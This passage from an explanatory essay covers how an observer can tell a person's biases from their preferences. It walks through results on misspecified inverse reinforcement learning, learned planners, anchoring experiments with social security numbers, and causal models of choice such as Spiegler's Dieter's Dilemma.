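$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi}) \big]$$

$w^*$ is the true value of $w$, $\hat w$ is the estimate, and the right-hand side averages the divergence between the real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\hat\pi$ over the states that the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which says that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a certain amount as $w$ changes. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive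 again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample to this. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The bound can also be too loose to help. Suppose the observer of the overconfident student knows that $L$ is between 0 and 6. The divergence between the student's choices and the assumed ones is about 1.66 and $c$ is about 0.0066, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 500. The range of $L$ already limits it to 36, so the bound adds no information. The actual squared error is 16. For a student who is barely overconfident, with $g = 0.49$, the same calculation limits the typical error to 0.27, and the actual error is 0.1. The theorem is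 therefore useful for planners that are already nearly right.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. The reward error grew with the divergence but without sudden jumps, which is better than the theorems guarantee. They then collected landings from ten real people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a single policy to imitate all ten. As they blended more of this policy into a near-optimal pilot, the inferred reward kept improving.

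That is encouraging, though the test was easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The improved models were also mixtures of the wrong planner and the right one, so each change was bound to bring the model closer to the right one. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model by hand cannot be sure that it will make the model more accurate.

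### Which errors are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask which mistakes leave the useful part of the answer intact. They give the observer unlimited data and consider two standards. A lenient one is that the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter one is that it ranks all policies in the same order. For an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice, the results are as follows:

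| What the observer has wrong | Best policies guaranteed? | Ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rationality parameter $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, though the best action is still the most common in every state | Yes | No |
| A bias that makes a worse action the most common somewhere | No | No |
| How much the person discounts the future | No | No |
| How actions change the world | No | No |

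An observer can identify the best policies correctly and still get the ranking wrong. Suppose a diner likes noodles best, then curry, then soup, but orders them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time, perhaps because soup is at the top of the menu. The observer correctly infers that noodles are the favourite but wrongly ranks soup above curry. If the noodles run out, an assistant that relies on this observer will order soup.

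The overconfident student belongs in the third row because they wait more often than they start. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best action is even worse off, because every mistake is harmful under that assumption.

Even the guarantee for $\beta$ applies only in the environment where the observer watched the person. Suppose a student with accurate beliefs has $\beta = 2$ and values free time at $L = 2$, but the observer assumes $\beta = 1$. The student's log-odds of waiting are $2(L-5) = -6$, so the observer solves $L - 5 = -6$ and infers that free time is worth −1. The observer still correctly advises starting this paper now, but would give the same advice for an easier paper where waiting loses only half a point in expected reward and the student would rather have the two weeks off.

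A nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had earlier expected. They prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies identically, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are unrelated. If the observer has the discount factor wrong by any amount, then in any environment where actions matter, the observer cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5. The same is true of any error in the assumed effects of actions.

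The reason is the ambiguity mentioned earlier, that an observer can add an amount to the reward for reaching a state and take it away again afterwards. Suppose the observer thinks that a person's discount factor is 0.99 per step, and consider a reward function that pays 990 extra points for entering a park and charges 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. At a factor of 0.99 these cancel exactly, so the observer cannot rule this reward function out. If the person's factor is really 0.98, they don't cancel:

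$$990 - 0.98 \times 1000 = 10$$

Each visit to the park is now worth 10 points for no reason, so an assistant that plans with the correct factor will keep going there. If the two amounts were a thousand times larger, each visit would be worth 10,000 points. No matter how close the two factors are, some pair of amounts will outweigh everything the person really wants.

Almost nobody would find such a reward function plausible, and an observer can exclude it by considering fewer candidates. Skalse and Abate accept that this may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still among the candidates. Their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee.

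Another of their theorems shows that for any planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward function, including the Boltzmann one, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can turn the inferred preferences into their opposite. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it happens when the person hardly cares. A student with $\beta = 1$ who gains 0.002 points by starting will start 50.05% of the time, and one who loses 0.002 points will start 49.95% of the time. Confusing the two puts the inferred reward function at the maximum distance from the truth, because the distance measure ignores how strong preferences are, but acting on the mistake would lose the student only 0.002 points.

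These results seem to contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who also derived a bound for people more short-sighted than the observer thinks, and found that it shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the trick with the park. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two tiny reward functions can be close together and still be opposites. Both objections are mathematically sound, but they matter little when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad.

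Assuming the right kind of bias may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. Evans and colleagues could learn something about Alice and Beth because they considered only a few places that either woman might want to visit.

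### When a bias helps the observer

A bias can be a source of information as well as an obstacle. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly.

Their clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars in it. The driver also wants to keep up a certain speed, and the observer is trying to find out which of four possible answers describes how much this matters to the driver. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whichever answer is true, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges there if speed matters little, but if it matters a lot, this driver tries to get past the front car and goes off the road. The observer can then tell a strong preference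 for speed from a weak one.

Picking one of four equally likely answers takes 2 bits of information. The driver who looked seven steps ahead supplied 0.006 bits, the one who looked five steps ahead 0.81, and the one who looked three steps ahead 1.00, which is enough to halve the possibilities.

Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a rational person's choices show which option is best but not how much better it is, as with the diner who ordered noodles every night. In those cases, the size of the difference can be inferred exactly from how often a Boltzmann chooser picks each option.

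To see how general this is, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. At some strength, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses made the reward function easier to infer than rational behaviour did. The comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that irrational people are usually easier to read.

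The benefit also depends on the observer having the right model. When the observer assumed Boltzmann choice instead, the results could be worse than not watching. With four equally likely answers, someone who has seen nothing gives the true one a probability of 25%, while a confident observer who assumes the wrong planner might give it 5%. In one simulation, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good.

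Approximate models did better than the worst-case theorems might suggest. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often inferred rewards more accurately than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon, also caused less error than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. With only 64 candidates, the tests probably included few of the far-fetched reward functions on which the theorems rely.

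### Learning the planner

Researchers can make the assumed planner more accurate by adding biases by hand, or they can try to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues ran the first test of the second approach. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, so its weights would capture whatever biases a person has.

An unrestricted planner can explain any behaviour with any reward function, so the researchers needed further assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They admit that this is a strong assumption, because people may have special heuristics for particular tasks. It is also insufficient, because maximising a reward function and minimising its negative produce the same behaviour in every environment. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows what the person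 wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

Each of these leads to its own algorithm. With known rewards, the observer

1. trains the network on the tasks where the rewards are known, until it reproduces the person's policies
2. freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until its output matches what the person did there.

Without known rewards, the observer

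1. simulates an optimal agent in random environments and trains the network to imitate it
2. infers a first set of rewards from the person's behaviour, using this near-optimal planner
3. adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour better.

The network was a *value iteration network*. Value iteration uses the values of neighbouring squares to calculate how good each square of a map is, and repeats this until the values settle. The network has the same structure, but training sets the weights in the calculation, so it can learn to plan badly in a particular way.

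Each test environment was a random 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. The six simulated demonstrators were an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent, an overconfident agent and an underconfident agent. Each also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann choices from the same values, for twelve in all. For each demonstrator, the observer had 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards, and the observer had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

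To score an inferred reward function, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with it and calculated how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table gives their overall averages, along with separate averages for the six noise-free and the six noisy demonstrators, calculated from their individual scores:

| Observer's planner | Noise-free | Noisy | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
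| Network, assuming Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| The same, without the near-optimal starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning is small compared with the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, where an exact planner scores 98.1% and the network with known rewards scores 86.9%.

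Their own scores support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner averages 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below either learned planner, because it fails on most of the noisy ones. It scores 8.7% on both the Boltzmann demonstrator and the noisy overconfident one, and about 48% on each noisy hyperbolic discounter. The comparison does not include an exact planner that accounts for noise, which would have been a fairer rival.

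The paper's text and results table also differ slightly on one result. In the text, the algorithm without known rewards gets 86.2% on the optimal demonstrator, but in the table that figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turns. The algorithm as described trains them together and gets 88.5% in the table. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

More importantly, it is unclear whether the networks learned any biases. For the noise-free demonstrators, learning the planner was hardly better than assuming everyone is optimal. This may be because the score depends mostly on finding the best square, and a biased demonstrator who still reaches that square reveals where it is. Much of the learned planner's advantage in the overall averages comes from handling both noisy and noise-free demonstrators, while each fixed assumption handles only one kind well.

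The best evidence for learning a systematic bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The network with known rewards scored 98.5% on the naive discounter and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% when assuming Boltzmann choice. Without known rewards, the learned planner scored 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming Boltzmann choice. So where learning a bias clearly improved the scores, the observer already knew what the person wanted in thousands of other tasks.

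The impossibility theorem explains the 2.6%. Without the near-optimal starting point, nothing steered the network towards a sensible split between planner and reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that had the starting point. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, partly because several actions are often equally good, even though its inferred rewards were almost perfect. Choosing between these models by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with the useless reward function.

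### From simulated people to real ones

Laidlaw and Dragan took a different route. They kept the reward function fixed and looked for a better description of how people fall short of it. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to earn. Better policies are more likely, but each person has one policy and sticks to it, so an observer can learn someone's habits by watching.

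Take the person who walked to work by route A four days running, though route B is better. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone favours one of the two routes and takes it 90% of the time, and that 10% of people favour A. Someone who favours A has a 0.656 probability of taking route A four days running, while someone who favours B has a 0.0001 probability. After the four days, the observer is over 99% sure that this person favours A, and predicts route A for the fifth day with a probability of about 90%.

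Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random list of numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that were varied and did well. They tested this model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players make and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they used, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although it had no human data before the game and less than three minutes to adapt.

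This shows that people's errors in the game are consistent enough to learn quickly, at least when the observer knows the goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they left that to future work. Inferring rewards would bring back the old difficulty, since someone who always takes route A may simply like it. The model also assumes that people are fairly close to optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that it assumes people's policies don't change over time, so it could mistake a beginner's errors for a settled habit.

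In more recent work on real people, researchers learn only a limited part of the planner. In the mixture that Kim and colleagues fitted to pedestrians and drivers, for example, only the planning depth can vary. This rules out most of the strange planners that an unconstrained network could find, but the model then has to represent a person's other biases as changes in depth or as things the person wants. Kim and colleagues imitated people better when they learned the reward before the choice of depth than when they trained the two together. They also describe work by Yao and colleagues (2024), who infer a separate discount rate for each agent and a reward shared by all agents.

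None of this lets researchers score results for real people the way Shah and colleagues could for simulated ones. Chan and colleagues also used simulations, and they explain why. To check an inferred reward function against a real person, researchers need to know what that person wants, which they can learn only by asking or watching. Either way, they must assume which biases affect what the person says or does, and if that assumption is wrong, the check will be wrong in the same way.

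## How can a causal model separate a bias from a preference?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern only what a person does in each situation. Two people can behave identically and still reach their choices by different steps. A *causal model* describes those steps with a set of variables and, for each one, an equation that shows how other variables determine its value.

Suppose someone is deciding how much to offer for a bar of chocolate. They observe the bar, form a belief about what it is like, and combine this belief with their tastes to get a sense of what the bar is worth to them. They also use a shortcut, which is to start from whatever number they have just seen and adjust. We can draw an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences:

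- bar → belief → worth ← tastes
- worth → offer ← shortcut ← number

If $V$ is what the bar is worth to the person, $N$ is the number and $Y$ is the offer, the equation for the offer might be

$$Y = V + w(N - V)$$

where $w$ is the pull of the number. At $w = 0$ the person offers exactly what the bar is worth to them, and at $w = 1$ they just repeat the number.

An observer could try to measure $w$ in a shop. Half the bars are good, worth £3 to each customer and tagged at £4. The other half are plain, worth £1 and tagged at £2. The customers have tasted both kinds, so they learn nothing from the tags. If $w = 0.1$, they offer £3.10 for a good bar and £1.10 for a plain one. The offers differ by £2 when the tags differ by £2, but mostly because the bars with higher tags are also worth more to the customers.

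Now suppose the observer shuffles the tags at random. Bars tagged at £4 then attract an average offer of £2.20, and bars tagged at £2 attract £2.00. The tag's real effect is therefore 20p, a tenth of the effect implied by the correlation. Shuffling the tags is an *intervention*. It removes the arrow from the bar's quality to its tag and leaves the other equations unchanged. Before the shuffle, the average offer for bars with a £4 tag was $E[Y \mid N = 4] = 3.10$. When the observer sets the tag to £4, the average offer is $E[Y \mid do(N = 4)] = 2.20$.

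Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, calls the removal of arrows "graph surgery", as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) note in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*. They also point out that an intervention doesn't need an experimenter. For example, a draft lottery disconnects military service from the social background that would otherwise influence who serves.

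### Prices and social security numbers

Social security numbers provide a lottery of this kind. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning any prices. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which answer decided whether a sale took place, so the students had a reason to answer both honestly.

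The table divides the students into fifths by their digits and gives the average of the most they would pay:

| Digits | Cordless keyboard | Rare wine | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $11.73 | $9.55 |
| Second | $26.82 | $22.45 | $10.64 |
| Third | $29.27 | $18.09 | $12.45 |
| Fourth | $34.55 | $24.55 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $37.55 | $20.64 |

Across the six products, the top fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth. Each average covers only about 11 students, so these ratios are rough, but the correlation between digits and offers was statistically significant for every product. A person's taste in wine doesn't affect their social security number, so we can reasonably read the correlation as an effect of the digits.

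A number can also influence an offer for a good reason. In a shop, a high price may be a sign of quality, so it can raise an offer by changing what the customer believes about the product. To rule out this explanation, Ariely and colleagues played participants an annoying sound, then asked how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students first converted the first three digits of their social security number into an amount of up to $9.99 and said whether they would listen again for that much. Students with high numbers then asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for students with low numbers.

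At the end, the students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus. The digits did not significantly affect its rank. So the number seems to have changed the price without changing how unpleasant the students found the sound, as we would expect if its arrow goes directly to the offer rather than through the worth. But a ranking is a coarse measure and could have missed a small effect.

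The students' choices were also quite orderly, with over 95% of them valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with only a range of acceptable prices, that an arbitrary number can determine where in that range their first answer falls, and that they then keep later answers consistent with it. If so, $V$ is not a single number, and the equation above is too simple. A student could firmly prefer the keyboard to the trackball and still have no price for either until someone asks for one.

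### The wheel and the nuts

Intervening on the digits shows that they affect the offer. But intervening on the quality of the wine would also affect the offer, and nobody would call that a bias. Armstrong isolates this problem with two cases in which a simplified person watches a film and then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one film, a character wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel. In the other, a character eats some of the bar, which reveals whether it has nuts.

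| What the film shows | What the person pays |
|---|---|
| The wheel gives £0.01 | £1 |
| The wheel gives £100 | £3 |
| The bar has no nuts | £1 |
| The bar has nuts | £3 |

An experimenter who controlled the films would measure an effect of £2 in both pairs of prices, though most people would call the first pair anchoring and the second a taste for nuts. The equation for the shortcut fits the wheel prices if $V$ is about £1.02 and $w = 0.02$, but the same prices also fit someone who likes to pay more after seeing a large number.

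To distinguish the cases, Armstrong looks at the steps inside. The person has two parts, a *modeller*, which represents the situation, and an *assessor*, which puts a price on things. They work as follows:

1. Both parts receive the film and the question.
2. The modeller sends the assessor a description of what to price.
3. The assessor returns a price, which may depend on the description and on the film.
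4. The modeller gives this price as the answer.

After the film with the wheel, the modeller sends the assessor only the question of how much a bar of chocolate is worth. The wheel still affects the assessor's price, because the assessor has also received the film. After the other film, the modeller sends the question and the information about nuts.

Armstrong then adds the normative assumption that any variable the modeller does not pass on is irrelevant to the person's reward function. Under this assumption, the wheel's influence is a bias and the liking for nuts is probably a preference.

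A second person could pay exactly the same prices with a modeller that does the reverse, passing on the number from the wheel but not the information about nuts. On the same assumption, this person prefers prices near the wheel's number and has a bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but would not call such a person human.

The extra information comes from inside the person. To use it, an observer has to identify which part of a real brain is the modeller and what its messages refer to. This is the labelling problem from the poker example. The observer also has to accept the assumption about messages. Someone who rejects it could say that whatever moves the assessor is what a person really cares about, and no brain scan would refute them. But if the assumption is right, it settles the cases of wheels, digits and many other influences at once.

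### The rude vendor

Almost everyone agrees that paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number is a bias, and that paying more because the chocolate is delicious is a preference. *Three anchorings* describes a less clear case, in which two vendors sell the same chocolate and one of them is very rude. The post predicts that people would pay the rude vendor less but disagree about whether this is a bias. Rudeness does not change the chocolate, but it may be reasonable to take it into account when dealing with someone.

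A causal model divides the disagreement into parts, because rudeness could lower the price in more than one way. A buyer may not want a rude person to have their money, or the rudeness may put the buyer in a bad mood, so that they expect to enjoy the chocolate less than they will. We could test this by telling the buyer that the money will go to somebody else. The offer should recover if the buyer didn't want the rude person to have the money, but stay low if the bad mood was the cause.

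Most people would probably call the first buyer's motive a preference about people rather than chocolate, and the second buyer's expectation a mistake. But a third buyer might be so upset that the chocolate does give them less pleasure. Their low offer then accurately reflects how much they will enjoy it, even though an irrelevant insult caused it. We could know every arrow in a causal model of this buyer's decision and still disagree about whether to correct the offer.

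### The person's model of themselves

People can often say which influences on their choices they regard as mistakes. Armstrong therefore proposes to treat the reward function that people believe they have as their real one. Suppose a keyboard is worth $30 to a student and $w = 0.3$. The student will offer $24.60 with the digits 12 and $47.40 with the digits 88. If we asked beforehand, the student would predict an offer of $30 in either case, because their model of themselves does not include the digits. Under Armstrong's proposal, the digits therefore count as a bias, but the quality of the keyboard does not, because the student expects it to affect the offer.

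This relies on the student's false prediction of what they will do, and the proposal assumes that they are right about what they want.

There is better evidence when the person knows about the influence. Suppose the student can choose in advance to cover up the digits. If they do so whenever they know about the effect, but not otherwise, they are trying to stop the anchor from influencing them. So two tests for a bias are whether the person's model of their own values omits the influence and whether the person would act to block it.

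Alice and Beth, in the donut shop example, each meet one of these tests. Naive Alice's model of herself leaves out the temptation, and sophisticated Beth acts to block it. At least in these two cases, the self-model is therefore a reason to treat the undiscounted reward function as the true one, as Evans and colleagues did.

Addiction makes the tests harder to apply. A smoker who wants to quit knows that they will crave a cigarette after dinner. Their model of their own *behaviour* includes the craving, so the first test works only if we can separate that model from their model of their own *values*. The second test can give conflicting results. In the morning, the smoker may throw away the packet to block the influence of the craving. In the evening, they may block the influence of that morning's resolution by buying another packet and avoiding the friend who promised to help them quit.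 To decide which of these actions reveals a bias, we have to decide whether the smoker has better judgement in the morning, and we can't use the tests to decide that.

Self-assessments can also change while the experience stays the same. Imagine a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether it satisfies their real preferences, perhaps after introspection, a new argument or a look at their brain scans. We could use the philosopher's idealised preferences instead, but more thought might never settle the matter, or might lead to different views depending on the order of the arguments. Armstrong thinks there is no answer in principle to whether some drives are values or biases, but that people can still make good judgements in practice.

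A person's model of their values can also be wrong. An interviewer who believes they judge applicants only on merit may be prejudiced, and the omission test classes the prejudice as a bias, which seems right. But suppose someone believes they do not care about being admired, yet spends a lot of money on clothes that other people will notice. The same test classes their wish for admiration as a bias, although many of their friends would call it one of their strongest preferences. The blocking test has a similar weakness, because a person whose parents taught them that dancing is sinful may carefully avoid dances they would love.

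It may also be difficult to find out what causal model a person holds. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, in which people spent 100 rounds learning how three yes-or-no variables affected one another. Participants then stated how likely outcomes would be after different interventions, and drew diagrams of the causes. Their stated probabilities predicted their choices well, but their diagrams predicted neither their choices nor their stated probabilities. The experiment concerned a system outside the participants, so it is only indirect evidence about self-knowledge, but it suggests that what we learn about a person's model depends heavily on how we ask.

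### When the person has the wrong causal picture

So far the causal model has been an observer's description of a person, but people also have causal models of the world, and some biases are errors in those models. People do seem to understand that their own choices are interventions. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) found that participants chose according to the causal structure of a situation. Ambuehl and colleagues describe one of the experiments, which had two versions with the same correlations. In one version an action caused a second variable, and in the other the action was an effect of it. Participants who only observed the action drew the same conclusion about the second variable in both versions. When someone chose the action deliberately, participants thought the second variable was more likely to be present in the version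 where the action caused it, which is correct.

A person can reason correctly about interventions and still start from the wrong graph. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, works through an example called the Dieter's Dilemma. A dieter is healthy half the time, whatever they do. They can take a supplement, which has no effect on their health but keeps the level of a certain chemical in their blood normal. Without the supplement, the level is abnormal whenever they are ill. The true graph and the one in the dieter's mind are

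- true: supplement → chemical ← health
- believed: supplement → chemical → health

The dieter has mistaken a symptom for a cause. Being healthy is worth 1 point, and taking the supplement costs $k = 0.3$. Suppose the dieter has taken it on 400 of the last 600 days:

| | Days | Healthy | Chemical normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the supplement | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Without it | 200 | 100 | 100 |

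The supplement is useless, because the dieter was healthy on half of the days with or without it. But the dieter uses their own causal graph instead of comparing those two rates, perhaps because they track only the chemical. With the supplement the chemical is always normal, and without it the chemical is normal half the time. The dieter was healthy on 300 of the 500 days when the chemical was normal, or 60%, and never when it was abnormal. So they put the chance of being healthy at 60% with the supplement and 0.5 × 60% = 30% without it. The apparent benefit is 0.3 points, which equals the supplement's cost.

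In general, if the dieter takes the supplement on a fraction $q$ of days, its apparent benefit is

$$\frac{1}{2(1+q)}$$

The apparent benefit falls as $q$ rises, because more of the normal readings come from days when the dieter was ill. Their behaviour is stable only where the apparent benefit equals the cost, at $q = (1-2k)/2k$, which for $k = 0.3$ is two-thirds of days. If they took the supplement more often than that, it would seem not worth the cost and they would cut down, and if they took it less often, the benefit would seem to exceed the cost and they would take it more. Spiegler calls this stable point a *personal equilibrium*. At that point the dieter loses 0.2 points a day on average and has no reason to stop as long as they trust their graph.

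An observer who assumed that the dieter knew the true graph would probably conclude that they pay for a useless supplement because they enjoy taking it, and that the enjoyment is worth 0.3 points to them. An observer who knew the graph the dieter believed could explain the same behaviour by a wish to be healthy. The dieter's mistake is about the direction of an arrow rather than a probability, but the choice between explanations is the same as it was for the overconfident student.

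Acting on a causal mistake can also limit the damage it does. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2023) studies people who fail to control for a common cause. Suppose someone likes to swim on good days, when they feel well, and to rest on bad days. They also sleep better after good days. They may credit the swimming for the better sleep and start to swim on bad days too. But the more they swim on bad days, the weaker the correlation that misled them. If a good night's sleep is worth 1 point, the average loss in this example cannot exceed the share of good days times the share of bad days, which is never more than a quarter of a point. If people's behaviour did not affect the data they learn from, the loss could come close to a whole point.

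### What choices among interventions reveal

Offering the dieter an injection that makes the chemical normal and does nothing else could show whether they take the supplement because they are mistaken about their health or just because they enjoy it. A dieter with the wrong causal graph would pay for the injection, and one who just enjoys the supplement would not. Watching them take the supplement will not show the difference, because both would take it.

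Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that an observer can recover a person's whole causal model from how that person ranks all possible interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the chemical is abnormal, take the supplement". Suppose the person is indifferent between taking the supplement and taking it while someone also sets the chemical to normal. The observer can then infer that the person thinks the supplement would make the chemical normal anyway. Repeating this for other variables reveals the rest of the model.

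According to the theorem, the ranking satisfies five axioms if and only if the person acts as if maximising expected utility with some causal model, some utility function and some probabilities for the factors outside the model. One axiom rules out causal loops, and another requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The person must also be certain how the variables affect one another, but may be uncertain about the outside factors.

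A person's choices determine a unique causal model only under a stronger condition, which fails when the person does not care about some variable. Suppose a dieter knows the true graph and wants only to be healthy. They are indifferent to every change in the chemical, so we cannot infer from their choices what they think affects it.

In *Unintended Consequences* (March 2026), Halpern, Piermont and Vierø based a model of how causal beliefs change on this theorem. They cite it as showing that an observer can elicit both a person's utility function and their current causal beliefs from their choices. Their examples also show why ordinary behaviour may not be enough. An imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning in the belief that the sun would not rise without it. Because they never miss a day, they never see evidence against the belief, and someone watching them could not tell whether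 they perform the ritual for the sunrise or for its own sake. By contrast, a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras learns that the policy was a mistake after finding that people have started to breed cobras.

To find out what the tribe believes, we would have to offer them choices that never arise in their lives, and the theorem requires a great many of these. With three yes-or-no variables that the person can set, there are 27 simple interventions and about 280 billion conditional ones to rank. Ambuehl and colleagues consider this many choices impractical in experiments, and they make the same objection to a related method by Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, which derives a unique causal graph from a person's preferences. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, need only a person's random choices among ordinary options, but they assume that the person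 makes no mistakes when fitting their causal model to the data. All of these methods also assume that people maximise expected utility, but real choices often violate this assumption.

This approach can reveal only errors in a person's causal beliefs, even if an observer sees unlimited choices. Halpern and Piermont define utility over complete descriptions of a situation, which could include the number on a wheel. Someone who pays £3 for chocolate after the wheel gives £100, and £1 after it gives £0.01, can satisfy every axiom. By the theorem, this person then has a utility function on which chocolate is worth more when the wheel gives a high number. To call that a bias, the observer still needs a normative assumption that excludes the wheel's number from the utility function, such as one based on the person's model of their own values.

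## What data can fix where biases end and preferences begin?

The observer could call the wheel's effect on the price of chocolate a bias only by making an assumption that no choice could confirm. Other kinds of evidence also need assumptions, but these are often modest and most people would accept them. Different kinds of evidence also rely on different assumptions, so a conflict between two of them may reveal a mistaken assumption.

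The choices of the student who waits for 73% of papers imply only that $L = 1 + 10g$, where $L$ is the value of the free weeks and $g$ is how much the student thinks starting now helps. With good evidence about either one, we can work out the other.

### Known rewards and irrelevant changes

An experimenter who sets the reward doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. This works only if participants want what the experimenter pays for and not much else. Someone who earns 10p per correct answer may also want to go home early or try every button, and a model that omits these wants will treat their effects as biases. To use the inferred bias outside the laboratory, we must also assume that the person plans the same way there. Shah and colleagues relied on this assumption when they trained a network to learn a planner from tasks with known rewards.

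Money does not settle the reward completely, because people differ in how much an extra pound matters to them. Suppose a participant thinks a 50% chance of £100 is worth £25 and a 90% chance is worth £81. They may value money by its square root. A chance $p$ of winning $X$ pounds is then worth $c$ pounds, where

$$\sqrt{c} = p\sqrt{X}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = p^2 X.$$

They may instead value every pound equally but treat a chance of $p$ as if it were $p^2$, which also gives $c = p^2X$. An experimenter could offer this person thousands of single-prize gambles and never learn whether they prefer caution or misjudge the odds.

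How much someone values a gamble with two prizes can distinguish square-root utility from distorted odds. With square-root utility, an even chance of £100 or £36 is worth $(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6)^2 = £64$. With distorted odds, the better prize gets a weight of 0.25 and the other gets 0.75, so the gamble is worth $25 + 27 = £52$.

This is a good reason to collect choices on many different problems. *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) published more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 decision problems. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment on risky choice until then and used it to train neural networks that had to take the form of psychological theories. According to *Small Foundation Models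 of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), a network from this project captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It recovered an S-shaped utility function, on which each further pound won or lost matters less, and showed that the value people put on an outcome depends on its context.

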